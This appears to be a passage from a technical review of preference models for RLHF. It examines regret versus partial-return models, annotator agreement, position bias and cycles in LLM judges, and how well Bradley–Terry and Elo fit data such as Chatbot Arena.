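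Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to make a delivery, then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the average log-loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The regret model fits better, but a loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the observed choice a probability of only about 0.57, partly because the loss on a "no preference" answer can never be below 0.69.

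The better fit mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's were almost always slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. The comparison somewhat favours partial return, because Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs solely to help that model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

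The two accounts give the same probabilities for complete answers to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues show that this holds if both clips start in the same state, end the episode and involve no random transitions. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions. The distinction would matter if judges compared unfinished answers or single turns of a conversation.

Experimenters can also influence which rule people follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the partial-return model predicted choices best in the group trained to use partial return. Changing the question had a less precise effect. The regret model fitted the group asked about the change in expected return slightly better than the group asked about regret.

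### How far annotators agree

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons of personalized answers after three days and made the same choice 68.0 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, this would mean that the preferred answer wins with probability 0.80, a reward gap of 1.39. Participants repeated 73.9 per cent of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6 per cent of the 29 they had called "slightly better". This is consistent with stronger preferences reflecting larger reward gaps, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

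Agreement between people can be higher than this. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80 per cent of 300 samples, and language models did so on more than 90 per cent. Agreement between people and models was also around 80 per cent or higher, and the paper concludes from this that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. Agreement among models is weaker evidence of quality, because models with similar training may share biases. The Bradley–Terry likelihood treats each label as an independent observation, so mistakes the models share would count as repeated confirmation.

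Instructions also affect how often judges agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told its annotators to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors, and the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The fitted rewards are measured in units of the label noise, so clearer instructions can spread the rewards further apart even if the answers stay the same.

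Open-ended questions produce much less agreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human ratings per answer and found pairs of answers for which people were spread almost evenly over all the options. An even split could mean that everyone finds the answers about equal, or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences in a mixed population requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise labels are not enough. Asking the same people again would still help to distinguish the two cases, because people with strong preferences would stick to their choices.

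### Language models as judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two language models judge answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. Across four sets of three competing models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three competitors were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 per cent in all four sets, close to the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. The order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

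Position bias alone can produce a cycle. A judge that always prefers the first answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if each pair is shown in that order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging its judgments over both orders produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer intransitive cases than choosing an order at random. Some intransitive cases remained even on instructions where the model chose the same answer in both orders, so position bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity.

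*Voting with the Graph* (2025) separates cycles caused by random error from genuine ones, which can arise when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. A majority vote over enough repeated verdicts removes the random cycles and leaves the genuine ones. Published rates of intransitivity are hard to compare because definitions differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, counts a violation if a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie.

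*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four language models compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, yet 33 to 50 per cent of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents reached 67 per cent. Gupta and Kumar warn that inconsistency is widespread despite the low average, but much of the gap arises because eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being cyclic, 36 per cent of documents would have at least one cycle. The judge with that rate had cycles in 33 per cent.

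Mistral Small's verdicts were cyclic in 4.1 per cent of triples. If those cycles were independent, they would affect 90 per cent of documents, but they appeared in only 50 per cent, so they were concentrated in certain documents. On its worst document 17 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from coin flips and close to the maximum of 20. Gupta and Kumar also tried repairing the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with a Bradley–Terry ranking, this raised agreement with human ratings by the equivalent of one pair out of 28 for one judge, lowered it by the same amount for another, and had no effect for the other two.

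Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ranking people for housing or emergency care. The cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of people, n, increased. They contrast this with a simulated Bradley–Terry judge, whose cycle rate falls in proportion to 1/n². However, their simulation spaces the items' rewards equally, so adding items widens the range of rewards, while the real test draws random subsets from a fixed group. All triples from that group are equally likely to appear in a random subset of any given size, so the expected cycle rate doesn't depend on n for any judge, including a perfect Bradley–Terry one. The constant rate is therefore not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

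Of the three models Pokharel and colleagues compared, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its rankings were the most stable when they repeated the process with new comparisons. Aggregation averages out many inconsistent verdicts, and a judge can also be consistently wrong without producing any cycles.

All of these judges are old or small by 2026 standards. The stronger judge in Xu and colleagues' study was much more consistent than the weaker one, so current models may have lower rates of inconsistency.

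### Good predictions and trustworthy magnitudes

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets of real results. They fitted ratings to part of each dataset and, for most datasets, checked whether adding the two players' ratings from that part improved a new Bradley–Terry fit to the rest, which it should not do if the model holds. The test rejected the model on all eight datasets. One of them, which needed a slightly different version of the test, came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. It contained about 1.5 million comparisons of 129 language models, and with that much data even a tiny departure from Bradley–Terry can be statistically significant.

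Tang and colleagues then compared how well several rating systems predicted the next result. Elo, which comes from chess, keeps one number per player and adjusts it after each game in proportion to the prediction error. This fits the Bradley–Terry model incrementally. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and the pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate. The table shows the average log-loss, where lower is better.

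| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

A wrong model with few parameters can predict better than a more accurate one with many, because it needs less data. This explains Elo's lead in tennis. In Hearthstone, a card game with plenty of data on only 27 competitors, systems with more parameters predict better than Elo. Chatbot Arena has even more data per competitor, yet those systems do no better than Elo, which suggests that the departure of Chatbot Arena's data from the Bradley–Terry model has little effect on prediction.

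This is the best defence of the Bradley–Terry model for ranking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise calls it a useful approximation that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are a single number.

Rankings of language models also support the defence. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that intransitive verdicts may leave no coherent overall ranking. But Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged verdicts over instructions and both orders of each pair. A Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to comparisons of all pairs agreed better with Chatbot Arena than a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent. Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite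 order, rose from 0.821 to 0.863. This gain amounts to four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena's, and the Bradley–Terry ranking used ten times as many pairings.

Tang and colleagues caution that an unfavourable choice of opponents can make Elo rank players wrongly even when their true strengths form a consistent order. Pukdee and colleagues show that a misspecified fit also depends on which pairs judges happened to compare, because it converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model for those pairs.

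Good predictions are weaker evidence about the size of reward gaps. If the fitted gap is 6 and the true gap is 4, the log-loss on that pair rises by only 0.02, because the better response wins nearly every time in either case. An error of 2 between two equally good responses would raise it by 0.43. A learner that only ranks the two responses loses nothing by treating a gap of 4 as 6, but a KL-tilted policy with η = 0.25 and a uniform reference policy over the two responses loses 0.08 in every round.

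The choice of the logistic curve adds to the uncertainty about large gaps. A response that wins 99.9 per cent of its comparisons leads by 6.9 under the Bradley–Terry model, but by 5.6 under Thurstone's Gaussian model with the same error variance. On Chatbot Arena, the logistic rating system Glicko had a loss of 0.660 and the Gaussian system TrueSkill had a loss of 0.661. Such data give little reason to trust either system's large gaps as measurements.

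### Departures that would change the simulated results

Real labels are probably more informative than simulated ones, so the amount of noise in them does not undermine the simulations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, two independent verdicts on a pair can agree at most 61 per cent of the time. In their testbed, average agreement would be about 62 per cent if the rewards are unscaled. The human figures are higher, at 68 to 80 per cent, although memory or shared habits may have raised them somewhat.

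Small failures of additivity matter more for KL-regularized regret than for ranking. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68. Under the model, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus at 0.68, but the observed rate was 0.72, a discrepancy of 0.19 in log-odds. This is weak evidence that the judge departs from the model. The discrepancy would be about 1.5 standard errors if each instruction counted as one independent vote, and averaging over instructions can break additivity even if the judge follows the model on each one.

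Still, 0.19 is a useful reference value. A permanent error of that size in the gap between two responses adds about 0.004 to regret per round at η = 1. Sampling error adds about 1/(2t) in round t if every label compares those two responses, so the permanent error adds more after about 130 rounds. From then on, regret grows in proportion to T, not logarithmically as in the simulations. The error would not affect temperature-zero regret unless the two best responses had rewards within 0.19 of each other.

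Position bias could do more damage if the judge sees each pair in the order in which Wu and colleagues' loop draws it, with the current policy's response first. Responses that the policy favours then appear first more often and win more often, which can make the policy favour them more. With two equally good responses, a uniform reference policy and the position effect of 0.49 from the earlier example, the greedy learner turns a chance lead into a lasting preference when η is above about 4.2. At very large η, it can keep favouring a response that is worse by almost 0.49. Showing each pair in random order removes this feedback.

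Differences between judges could matter most, and random ordering does not correct for them. In the earlier example of a minority with strong preferences, they caused the learner a temperature-zero regret of 1.2 every round. The even splits on open-ended questions are consistent with such populations, but also with people who find the answers equally good. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to show the same people the same open-ended pairs several times.
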